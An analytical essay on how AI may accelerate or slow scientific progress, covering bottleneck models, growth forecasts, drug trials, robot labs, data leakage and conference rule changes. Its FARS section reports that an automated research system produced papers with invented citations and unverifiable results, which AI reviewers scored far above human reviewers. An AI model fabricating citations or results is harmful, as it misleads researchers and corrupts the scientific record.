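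In 2019, Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated which average fits real research in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. In every field, low values counted for more than they do in an ordinary average, and in the median field the harmonic mean fitted approximately. But they measured the effect of varying the people on a team, so nobody can be sure that machines combine in the same way. Jones also points to economics, where a computer does in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not understand the economy millions of times better.

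About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour. If AI made all the tasks behind that third infinitely productive, progress per dollar would rise by a factor of 2.25 under the harmonic mean. It would rise by a factor of 1.5 because those tasks would no longer hold the average down, and by another 1.5 because the laboratory could spend the money saved on its remaining tasks.

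That is already optimistic about AI, because the third includes buildings, microscopes and particle accelerators. The gains become large only when AI also takes over the work people do. The figures below come from Jones's formula, with unlimited AI productivity in every row.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Increase in progress per dollar |
|---|---|
| Half of those that machines already do | 1.44 times |
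| All of those that machines already do | 2.25 times |
| The same, plus a quarter of human tasks | 4 times |
| The same, plus half of human tasks | 9 times |
| The same, plus 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

To speed up science tenfold, AI has to take over roughly half of what human researchers now do, however capable it is. Beyond that point the gains rise steeply, because each further task AI takes over removes one of the few remaining obstacles. The forecast therefore depends much more on the share of tasks AI can do than on how well it does them.

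That share differs between fields. Pure mathematics is nearly all thinking, while drug development and particle physics depend heavily on experiments. Researchers could measure it field by field, as PaperBench did for machine learning by breaking the replication of 20 papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI managed 21% of the work in 2025, and models have improved greatly since. But machine learning is an easy case, because its experiments run on computers.

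### Ideas that get harder to find

Speeding up research by some factor does not permanently speed up the growth of knowledge by the same factor. Economists describe the relation with an idea production function, an equation that links new ideas to research effort and existing knowledge.

*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), starts from an equation that goes back to the economist Paul Romer. New knowledge per year equals ω × A × S, where A is existing knowledge, S is the number of scientists and ω is their productivity. If ω and S stay constant, knowledge grows by the same percentage every year.

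In practice ω has been falling across a range of fields, as Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in work that Agrawal and colleagues discuss in an earlier draft. Keeping up the same percentage growth takes more and more researchers. Each researcher may still add more in absolute terms than their predecessors did, as in the semiconductor industry, but the existing stock has grown faster than each researcher's contribution.

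*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) includes this difficulty in its forecasts. In its model, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to R/Q³, where R is research effort and Q is the stock of ideas. When the stock doubles, it takes eight times the effort to keep it growing at the same rate. If AI raised research effort tenfold and effort then stayed at that level, ideas would at first grow ten times as fast. By the time the stock had doubled, they would grow only 1.25 times as fast as before AI, and the rate would keep falling unless effort rose again.

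The exponent comes from past research by people, and AI might search for ideas differently. Agrawal and colleagues see AI's main promise in searching enormous numbers of combinations, such as the molecules that might bind to a protein. They write ω as the product of four factors, for generating questions, ideas, designs and tests.

Their multiplication is hard to reconcile with their own warnings about bottlenecks. If a tool makes design ten times as productive, the product also rises tenfold, even if testing remains slow. Under Amdahl's law, slow testing would cancel most of that gain. Multiplication does give a low total when one stage has almost no productivity, and some of the factors can improve only so far because they are probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. But this equation predicts a much larger benefit from speeding up a single stage than Benjamin Jones's does.

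### Charles Jones and Daron Acemoglu on economic growth

Agrawal and colleagues open their chapter with a disagreement between two leading economists. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add at most 0.90% to GDP in total over ten years. The same year, Charles Jones considered a world in which AI takes part in innovation and the economy grows by perhaps 10% a year. He used that figure in a thought experiment weighing the benefits of AI against a risk of human extinction, not as a prediction.

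Acemoglu adds up what firms save when AI takes over certain tasks from workers. These savings make existing products cheaper, but once firms have made the savings, growth returns to its old rate. Jones instead models how ideas are produced. If machines can produce ideas, the number of human researchers no longer limits how many ideas there are, and new ideas lead to better machines, which produce more ideas.

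Acemoglu mentions that AI could have "revolutionary effects" on science, with protein folding as an example, but leaves them out of his estimate because large advances do not seem likely within ten years. The 0.90% figure therefore estimates what AI would do for the economy if science stayed roughly as it was, and is not evidence that AI will do little for science. By 2026 that assumption had failed in mathematics. It may still hold for GDP, since proving a theorem about primes does not create anything to sell.

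American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's latest essay, notes that growth stayed at this rate even as computing power became 100 million times cheaper. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) attributes this to weak links, the slow tasks that limit the whole process even when other tasks speed up. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

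The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986, the cold made the seals brittle, and their failure destroyed the shuttle even though its other parts worked. Economists call such parts complements, because more or better engines cannot make up for a broken seal. Jones and Tonetti treat all the tasks in the economy as complements. In their model, if every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

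Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, and their formula implies that making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 1%. Doing the same for all cognitive labour, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by about 19%. The second figure climbs to 50% if tasks can replace one another a little more easily, so the result depends a good deal on how easily they can, which economists know only roughly.

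Jones and Tonetti then model automation spreading through both ordinary production and research. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and explodes around 2060, but only if AI automates the last weak links. If 3% of tasks are never automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

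The simulations are based on a history of automation that Jones and Tonetti obtained by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. They rightly call this measurement "heroic". They show how their historical results change when the automation rate is half as high, but such checks cannot establish that AI will follow the historical pattern.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) rejects that assumption and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case Jones and Tonetti consider. It expects automation much earlier than they do. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the two camps' disagreement largely to economists' view that weak links are a serious constraint. Weak links would matter little if AI could soon do almost every task, including physical ones, but even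 a few tasks it can't do would make them a severe constraint.

Agrawal and colleagues take a middle position. They agree with Jones that AI is already changing how people produce knowledge. Like Acemoglu, they expect bottlenecks, and they think scientists will have to learn new skills and reorganise their work before they see the benefits of AI. They assume that human judgement will remain necessary for at least the next ten years or so, especially where data are scarce and someone has to guess at a cause. They think even a rise in growth from 2% to 4% a year would be a transformation. Their position is sensible, but it depends on the assumption that judgement stays hard for AI, which is the point most in dispute.

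GDP is a poor measure of scientific progress. Conversable Economist observes that AI-based research might give people decades of healthier life, which could matter more than its effect on growth. GDP records what people spend on medicine but misses most of what they gain from being well. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that new ideas face barriers to implementation, so even a surge in discoveries could leave the economy largely unchanged. Slow change can still be large, and in slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones expects AI to change the world far more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

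### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei made the most quoted prediction of a great acceleration in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, counting from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he thought could come as early as 2026. By "powerful AI" he means something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that can work independently and direct experiments as well as think.

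In the speed-up formula, this is mainly a claim about s. For tenfold progress, AI must speed up work that takes up at least 90% of the total time, even if it reduces the time for that work to zero. Amodei therefore objects to treating AI as only a tool for analysing data. The AI in his essay is a virtual biologist that performs, directs and improves nearly everything biologists do, by controlling robots or telling people which experiments to run.

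Amodei thinks researchers could make major discoveries in biology ten times as often if more of them were brilliant. He argues that more than half of progress in the field comes from about one discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few people tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or expensive equipment. Many of the discoveries could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries also do not depend on one another, so many AI biologists could pursue them at the same time.

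CRISPR is a good example for Amodei, since nothing physical seems to have caused most of the delay. But it is a selected example, because we remember the neglected ideas that worked. A thousand AI biologists in 1990 would also have had plenty of other neglected ideas to consider, and someone would have had to test them even though most were useless.

Amodei concedes that several things slow biological research. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies in people take years or decades. Good data are scarce because thousands of other processes in a cell obscure the one a biologist wants to observe. Metabolism is so complex that it is very hard to change one part predictably. Regulation also slows clinical trials. Some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones, so Amodei is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in a single year, though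 open to 1,000 years in ten.

Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work. The statistics support this, since detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients. A drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial, and regulators approve it more readily. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, for example, received approval in nine months.

That was an unusually favourable case, because the virus was spreading so fast that researchers could compare infections in vaccinated and unvaccinated people within months. Testing a drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease takes longer, because even if the drug works perfectly, researchers must wait for the untreated group to fall ill. Amodei admits that ageing poses this problem, and hopes that AI will find better laboratory models or simulations, so that fewer trials in people are necessary. Perhaps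 it will, but biologists would first need results from people to show that the new models predict human outcomes.

Some readers think Amodei concedes too much. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum discussion of the essay, doubts that anyone can be confident such bottlenecks would remain if far more intellectual labour went into getting around them than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. This is a valid reason not to rule out faster progress, but not a basis for estimating how much faster it would be.

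### Grants, mice and permissions

Blekhman answers Amodei by listing what takes time in biomedical research. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and the funder may reject it. Recruiting people for a study takes years. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some disease models give no useful result until the animals have aged. Experiments fail, reagents arrive late, and shared instruments have waiting lists.

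Permissions also slow research. Ethics boards review studies on people, other committees review work with animals or dangerous microbes, and university lawyers negotiate over data and biological samples. New scientists need years of training, and those from abroad may wait months for a visa. Peer review adds more delay. Blekhman thinks AI currently improves almost none of this.

Some of these delays are easier to shorten than others. Policy can't change how fast mice age, but a funder could answer applications in four weeks, and Blekhman argues that this would do more for a project than analysing its data ten times faster. Some delays also overlap, so adding them up would overstate the length of a project. For example, a laboratory can finish its previous project while it waits for a grant. A few delays would disappear in Amodei's scenario, since an AI biologist doesn't need a visa or six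 years of training.

Even so, Blekhman describes research as it was in 2026, while Amodei describes what it might become with an AI that did not yet exist when he wrote. Blekhman draws a parallel with computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains arrived in the late 1990s, after firms had reorganised their work around computers. If science follows the same course, powerful AI could arrive on Amodei's schedule and biology could still take another decade to speed up, because universities and regulators would have to change first.

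### The Genesis Mission

The US government aims to double scientific productivity within ten years, a more modest target than Amodei's. Its programme for doing so is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy announced in late 2025 (Jeannot, 2026, *The Industrialization of Research*). The mission is to connect supercomputers, AI systems and quantum technologies across the department's national laboratories. AI agents would propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret the results and choose the next step. The fields include energy, materials, biotechnology, nuclear security and the electricity grid. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, one of the mission's architects, has compared its ambition to that of the Apollo programme.

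Doubling in ten years means about 7% more each year. By the speed-up formula, to finish projects in half the time with AI that works ten times faster, a laboratory must use it for work that now takes up about 56% of project time. With instant AI, the share would still be 50%. That looks feasible in computational work, where simulations and coding take up much of the day, but hard in fields where researchers spend most of their time waiting for samples or particle accelerator time. The national laboratories have an advantage over universities here, because the department that runs the programme also runs many of the instruments.

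How the department measures productivity will matter at least as much. Doubling the number of papers would be comparatively easy and would show only that output had risen. Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French institute Inria, adds that the mission serves American competition with China as well as science, so its managers may prefer quick, impressive-looking results. If ideas also keep getting harder to find, some of the gain will only maintain the current pace of discovery.

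### What AlphaFold changed and what it left alone

AlphaFold offers the longest test so far of what happens when AI removes one slow step. Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for it, has described it as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". That figure assumes that each of its 200 million predicted structures would have taken a doctoral student five years. Without AlphaFold, researchers would have worked out only a few thousand structures that mattered, so nearly all of the billion years is work that nobody would have done.

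AlphaFold has still changed structural biology. Before planning an experiment, biologists can now look up a plausible shape for a protein that might once have taken years to determine. A 2025 analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. A good prediction makes an experiment easier to interpret, so free predictions can lead to more experiments rather than fewer. Some of the difference may reflect which laboratories adopt new tools early.

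The gain is much narrower for drug discovery. A protein's structure helps chemists find a molecule that binds to it, but they still have to learn whether blocking the protein helps patients, whether the molecule reaches the right tissue, and what else it does in the body. Benjamin Jones cites AlphaFold as a radical improvement in one task that has not, on its own, sped up drug discovery very much. He bases this on how drug development works and does not measure the effect.

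Agrawal and colleagues report early signs that specialist laboratories have responded to AlphaFold by hiring more biologists to interpret and verify AI predictions. If this holds up, AlphaFold has moved the bottleneck from finding protein structures to testing hypotheses based on them, and has for now increased demand for human researchers in that slower step.

### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

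A drug goes through three main phases of trials. Phase I mostly tests its safety in a small group, phase II tests whether it seems to work in patients, and phase III compares it with existing treatment or a placebo in a large group. AI could design molecules faster or design ones that fail less often. Reducing failures would be worth far more, because trials take most of the time and money.

In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues tallied the clinical trial results of molecules discovered with AI. Between 80% and 90% succeeded in phase I, well above the industry's historical average. About 40% succeeded in phase II, which is close to the usual rate. The phase II sample was small, and later trials will have changed the count, but the pattern makes sense. AI has learned a great deal about what makes a molecule safe and easy for the body to absorb. But nobody may yet know whether a given protein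 causes a disease, and the literature AI relies on is often wrong about it.

Rentosertib is a more hopeful case, because Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the drug's target protein and the molecule itself. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a phase II trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each of these two groups had fewer than 20 patients, too few to settle whether the drug works.

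AI could not shorten the 12 weeks, because doctors cannot see whether a drug slows scarring of the lungs until the scarring has had time to progress. A phase III trial has to follow more patients for longer, so drugs that chemists design with 2026 AI models will mostly produce their decisive results in the 2030s. For the next few years, trial results will mainly reflect older and weaker AI, so they will be limited evidence for either side.

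### Robot laboratories

If experiments are the bottleneck, automating them is the obvious remedy. Robots can work at night and make each measurement the same way. In 2020, Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool used a mobile robot to search for better catalysts for producing hydrogen from water with light. It ran 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times as active as those it started with.

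Lab robots can raise throughput, the number of experiments per day, without reducing latency, the time from the start of one experiment to its result. This hardly matters for catalysts, which react within hours, because the robot can use today's results to plan tomorrow's mixtures. But suppose each round takes six months because mice have to age. Ten thousand robots could test ten thousand drugs at once, but a project that needs five rounds, each building on the last, would still take two and a half years. More robots speed up such research only to the extent that running more experiments at once reduces the number of rounds needed.

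Some delays come from how work is organised, and a company can remove those by spending money. Capable, a start-up in San Francisco, announced in 2026 that it could go from an AI's drug design to experimental data within 24 hours. According to Blekhman, only one of the six parts of its platform, drug design, is AI in the usual sense. The others cover computing infrastructure, rapid chemical synthesis, quality control, and tests in cells and mice. Capable built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and keeps veterinarians on standby. It was also hiring engineers to connect robot arms and liquid-handling machines.

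Blekhman concludes from this that the speed-up came from reorganising the laboratory and not from AI, but it seems fairer to credit both. A 24-hour laboratory is of little use if chemists need three months to think of the next molecule, so it is worth building only if design is also fast. Some questions also take longer than a day to answer. Researchers can find out within hours whether a drug reaches a mouse's blood, but not whether it extends the mouse's life.

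Cost matters as well as speed. Keeping veterinarians on standby and machines idle costs money, and Benjamin Jones measures progress per dollar. A laboratory that works twice as fast at three times the price gets less done on a fixed budget, though a company racing a competitor or a government facing a pandemic may gladly pay for the speed.

Practical limits can also change an experiment before any robot starts work on it. A reader commenting on Blekhman's article pointed out that Robin, a system that looked for macular degeneration treatments, had proposed experiments with cells taken directly from the eye and with natural debris from light-sensitive cells. The laboratory used a standard cell line and plastic beads, which were quicker and easier to get. It therefore tested something slightly different from what Robin had proposed.

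The same reader suggested a way to check the AI's ranking when a laboratory receives more AI proposals than it can try. Over many rounds, the laboratory would test two or three lower-ranked candidates along with the top ones. If the top candidates do no better, the laboratory could choose at random instead. If they do much better, the AI is saving experiments, which matters more in a slow field than saving hours at a desk.

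## How a flood of papers can slow progress

A laboratory that receives more AI proposals than it can test can ignore most of them, but a conference has to judge every paper it receives. Scientists then have to decide which accepted papers to read. In the slowdown scenario, the increase in papers from AI overloads both steps, so knowledge grows more slowly even though individual researchers work faster.

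### From cheap papers to slower progress

When AI makes papers easy to write, researchers publish more, because universities and funders reward them for publishing a lot. Checking a paper still takes an expert about as long as before. Reviewers and readers therefore give each paper less attention and rely on quick signs of quality, such as good writing, which AI can now produce easily. More errors get published and stay uncorrected for longer. New ideas go unnoticed, so they don't replace weak theories.

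A flood of papers can slow progress even if AI also helps people do good work. Suppose researchers in a field submit 1,000 papers a year, 100 of them good, and reviewers accept 80% of the good papers and 10% of the others. The field then publishes 80 good papers and 90 weak ones, so a scientist with time to read 100 of them will find about 47 good ones.

Now suppose AI doubles the number of good papers and quadruples the number of weak ones, while reviewers stay as careful as before. They accept 160 good papers and 360 weak ones. The scientist who reads 100 of these finds about 31 good ones, fewer than before even though the field has produced twice as many. Better search or well-informed colleagues could help the scientist find as many good papers as before, so a flood of papers does not have to slow progress.

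### The production-progress paradox

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that scientists were overproducing papers long before ChatGPT. The rate of publication grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, doubling every 12 or 13 years. Between 2000 and 2021, the seven largest funders, including the US, China and Japan, quadrupled their investment in research and development. Yet progress stayed constant or slowed by the measures Narayanan and Kapoor consider, and they call this the production-progress paradox. They compare speeding up production to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the jam.

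They offer two reasons why more papers could mean less progress. One is that scientists have limited attention. Johan Chu and James Evans found that when a field publishes many papers, citations go increasingly to already famous papers. Scientists can't compare thousands of new papers, so they fall back on the ones everybody knows, and an unfamiliar idea has little chance of catching on.

The other reason is that hiring committees count papers and grants, because they can't wait the decades it can take to recognise a breakthrough. Someone who spends five years on a hard problem may have one paper or none to show for it. Peter Higgs, who won a Nobel Prize for predicting the Higgs boson, thought no modern university would have considered him productive enough to employ.

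If overproduction is slowing science, AI will probably make the slowdown worse. Another possible explanation is that scientists have already made the easy discoveries. Narayanan and Kapoor don't find this convincing, because new tools keep opening new fields, such as molecular biology and computer science, and physicists in the 1890s thought their subject was nearly finished just before a revolution in it. These examples are a good reason to doubt claims that a field is exhausted. But the average discovery may still take more work than it used to, as the falling research productivity in Bloom's figures suggests. If so, science needs more effort, and AI could supply it.

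### The dispute over whether progress has slowed

Nobody can measure scientific progress directly. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on five indirect measures, and each has problems.

| Measure | Finding | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Citation patterns | "Disruptive" papers make up a shrinking share of all papers | Citation habits change over time |
| New phrases in paper titles | The variety grew until the early 2000s, then stagnated | A new idea need not bring a new phrase |
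| Scientists' ratings of Nobel-winning discoveries | Discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s seem about equally important | The comparison stops in the 1980s |
| Age of Nobel-winning discoveries | The share less than 20 years old fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015 | Good discoveries may simply be waiting longer for a prize |
| Gains in chips, crops and life expectancy | Each gain takes more researchers | This measures the cost of progress, not its speed |

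Citation patterns are the most disputed evidence. Michael Park and colleagues count a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. The first papers on plate tectonics would be good candidates, because geologists who accepted that continents move no longer needed theories about a cooling Earth. But authors now cite more papers than they used to, so they are more likely to cite both the new work and the old, whatever they think of either. Another critique attributes the apparent decline in disruptiveness to a plotting error. The measure also implausibly classes AlphaFold as not disruptive.

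Even taken at face value, most of these findings are consistent with breakthroughs arriving at a steady rate, with each requiring more people and money. Park's figures show that the number of disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the number of other papers grew. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that progress has clearly fallen relative to papers, people and money, but that it is much less certain whether total progress has fallen. The findings are therefore good evidence that science is getting more expensive, but not that it is slowing down.

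A commenter on the essay objected that it discusses the language models of July 2025, while the people who predict a century of progress in a decade have very different future AI in mind. This is a fair objection to using the paradox as a forecast, because AI that proves famous theorems adds to progress directly, and no trend from 1900 to 2015 could have captured that. The objection is weaker against the argument about attention, which applies to good papers as well as bad ones.

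### Data leakage

Narayanan and Kapoor's most concrete evidence concerns errors in research that uses machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples. Researchers normally train a model on some of their data and test it on the rest. The test is fair only if the model has not already seen the answers. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines data leakage as a false relationship between the inputs and the outcome, created by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. Leakage usually makes the model look better than it is.

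Suppose a hospital has ten scans from each of 100 patients, half of whom have a disease. A researcher shuffles the 1,000 scans, trains a model on 800 and tests it on the other 200. Nearly every patient in the test also appears in the training data, so the model can learn to recognise a patient's ribs and recall the diagnosis. It might score 95% on the test and do no better than chance on new patients. The researcher should have put all of each patient's scans in either the training set or the test set.

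A single column of data can also cause leakage. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it.

By May 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 648 affected papers in 30 fields, with leakage involved in every field. One survey of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and a radiology survey found them in 16 of 62.

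We can't infer from these figures what share of AI-based research is wrong. Experts are more likely to survey a field if they already suspect trouble, which raises the share of errors they find. But most of the surveys checked only the text of the papers, not the code, so they will have missed errors. Nearly all of the papers used older kinds of machine learning. An AI agent that writes the analysis today could make the same mistakes faster or catch them.

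Finding leakage takes a lot of work, as a case from political science shows. Several papers in leading journals reported that complex models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan went through the code and data of four such papers and found leakage in all of them. Once they corrected it, the complex models did not do substantively better. Most peer reviewers only read the paper, and no one could have found any of these errors that way.

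Errors like these can last for years. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a cancer paper, published in *Nature* in 2020, that had more than 600 citations by the time anyone discovered leakage in it in 2023. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that papers using AI attract more citations than other papers, so mistakes in them may also spread further.

Accurate models can also keep a weak theory in use. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements very well, because they added another small circle to an orbit whenever a prediction failed. Better predictions alone would never have led them to put the Sun at the centre. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will add the equivalent of those circles in many fields. The worry is plausible, but they give no example of AI already having this effect on a whole field.

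### Good writing as a sign of good research

Reviewers have never had time to rerun every analysis, so they partly judge a paper by how well it is written. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) provides the best evidence that AI has made this shortcut unreliable. It covers 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science and other subjects), 676,000 from SSRN (mostly social science and law) and 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology).

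To detect AI use, the team had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then compared the two versions to find which words were more common in the rewrites. They looked for the same pattern in abstracts written after ChatGPT's release. They counted an author as an AI user from the first paper that showed clear signs of AI use. The team then compared how many papers these authors posted before and after that point with the output of similar authors who showed no signs of using AI.

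AI use was associated with a 36% rise in output on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The rise was largest among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89% depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% among researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. AI seems to have saved the most time for people who find it hard to write in English, which is good for science because capable researchers should not lose months to grammar.

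The team then scored the complexity of the writing with a standard formula based on sentence and word length. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among papers with them. Reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. Editors who still treat complex writing as a sign of quality may now be favouring weaker papers.

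The reversal is firmer evidence than the size of the rise in output. The team used a paper to date each author's AI use, and people post papers in their busy periods, so some of the apparent rise could reflect timing. Early users of AI may also have already been more ambitious. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Their method also misses heavily edited AI text, and the data end before the stronger models that appeared from late 2024 on.

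One of their findings counts against the slowdown scenario. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26% more often than before, relative to people who came from Google. They also opened newer and less-cited papers. Authors who used AI to write showed a similar shift in what they cited. If this continues, AI could help readers find obscure papers that a flood would otherwise bury, although these findings don't show whether AI narrows what scientists choose to study.

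### Papers written without people

The scientists in that study still did research, but in 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, which proposes an idea in machine learning, writes and runs the code, drafts a paper and reviews it. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* describes how the developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR in 2025. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One of the three scored 6.33, above the workshop's threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew all three after the review. People had picked the most promising work at each major stage, so the review tested the system's better papers.

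The Fully Automated Research System (FARS), from the Chinese company Analemma, showed what happens without that selection. Its first public run began in February 2026 and lasted 417 hours, or about 17 days. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that the system produced 166 papers on AI for about $186,000, or $1,120 each. The company gave FARS nine broad topics, but most of the subjects it chose fell outside them. One group of agents read the literature and debated ideas, and others planned the experiments, ran them on a cluster of 160 graphics processors and wrote up the results. Nobody intervened during a project. FARS also wrote up failed experiments, which human researchers too often leave unpublished.

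The first scores looked impressive, but they came from an AI reviewer, which *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) identifies as PaperReview.ai. Ghebremeskel, Goredema and colleagues report an average of 5.05 out of 10, between the averages for all papers submitted to ICLR 2026 (4.21) and for those it accepted (5.39).

Human reviewers were much less impressed. Analemma selected 88 experienced volunteers, and 55 of them wrote 282 valid reviews of 140 papers. Their average rating was 3.17, on a scale where 6 means acceptance, and nobody gave a paper more than 6. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, only two averaged 6. Reviewers raised integrity concerns about 39 papers, more than a quarter of those they read, in categories that included invented citations and unverifiable results. They rated the papers' presentation higher than their soundness or contribution, the same pattern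 that Kusumegi and colleagues found in AI-assisted writing.

The human and AI scores are not strictly comparable. The AI scores covered only about the first hundred papers, and the volunteers could inspect the code and logs behind each paper. But the volunteers had instructions not to mark papers down for being short or reporting a negative result, which should have raised FARS's scores. The gap of almost two points is too large for the AI scores alone to serve as evidence of quality. FARS also used automated reviewers to decide which proposals to pursue, which may have favored the kinds of papers that AI reviewers score highly.

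FARS wrote 166 papers in 17 days, while the volunteers reviewing them had about three weeks and still left 26 unread. Papers like these may soon cost almost nothing to produce. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* lists a cost of $200 for 39 papers by Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent whose papers scored slightly higher than those by FARS with the same AI reviewer. That is about $5 a paper, far less than an hour of an expert's time to review it would cost.

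### Theoretical computer science changes its rules

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, which studies what computers can calculate and how fast. It received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 conferences. For 2027, the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600, and the public list shows 1,665. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 programme committee members, and every paper needs more than one reader.

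Other conferences report similar growth. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, submissions rose by 50% at one major theory conference and by 66% at another. ICLR received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

The STOC committee expects many mediocre papers, but it is also worried about good ones. AI has made it much easier to solve an important open problem without understanding it or why anyone cares about it. The resulting paper may be correct and still lead to a useless talk, because its author can't answer basic questions.

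The committee therefore adopted several experimental rules. No one may be an author of more than five submissions. Submissions are public online and carry their authors' names, which should discourage people from submitting unfinished work. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. Because submissions are public, reviewers can give a paper to an AI model without breaking confidentiality.

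The most unusual rule requires an author to explain each submission in a 20- to 30-minute video. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides, but a human author must appear and speak. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. This shifts some of the work of checking back to the author. Making the video takes an afternoon for someone with one paper they understand, but someone submitting five papers they don't understand would have to study them all first.

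Submissions still doubled under these rules. They might have risen more without the rules, and nobody can tell from the total how many of the extra papers came from AI. A limit of five does little if thousands of people each submit one paper.

### Judging researchers on a few works

Limits on submissions don't remove the reason for submitting. *What Counts as Impact?* (Turner, 2026) quotes an essay in which Blekhman argues that anyone can now easily generate a plausible biology paper without doing any research. If so, a hiring committee that counts papers is no longer measuring even the effort behind them.

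One proposal is for hiring committees to read only a few of each candidate's papers. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts recommends a practice already common in Europe, in which applicants attach three papers and the committee reads those. The committee uses the full publication list only to check that the candidate has enough experience. German and Dutch research funders also judge applicants on a few selected publications, and the European Research Council accepts up to ten. Huiberts admits that the practice is far from universal. Every hiring committee Huiberts served on used it, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did.

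The proposal removes the reward for a fourth paper, but producing more papers still gives a candidate some advantage. A candidate who generates a hundred papers with AI can pick the best three, and these will usually look better than the best three of five. The committee would also have to find out whether the candidate understands the three papers, for example by asking about them at the interview.

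Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, wants mathematics departments to decide which activities will stay valuable as AI improves, list them in job advertisements during the current hiring round, and reward them. This is difficult because departments disagree about what will stay valuable. But a doctoral student choosing a project now can't wait for the whole profession to agree.

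### Limits elsewhere

ICLR has also limited submissions for 2027. No author may appear on more than 20 papers, and people who have never published at a major AI conference may submit only one paper without an experienced co-author. ICLR reports that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author qualified to review for the conference. Organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review, and the rest were about half as likely to be accepted as papers by programme committee members, though some were excellent.

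The limit of 20 can hardly reduce the total, because fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. The rule for newcomers matters more, but they can easily get around it by adding the name of an experienced researcher who did not work on the paper. The organisers say they are watching for this.

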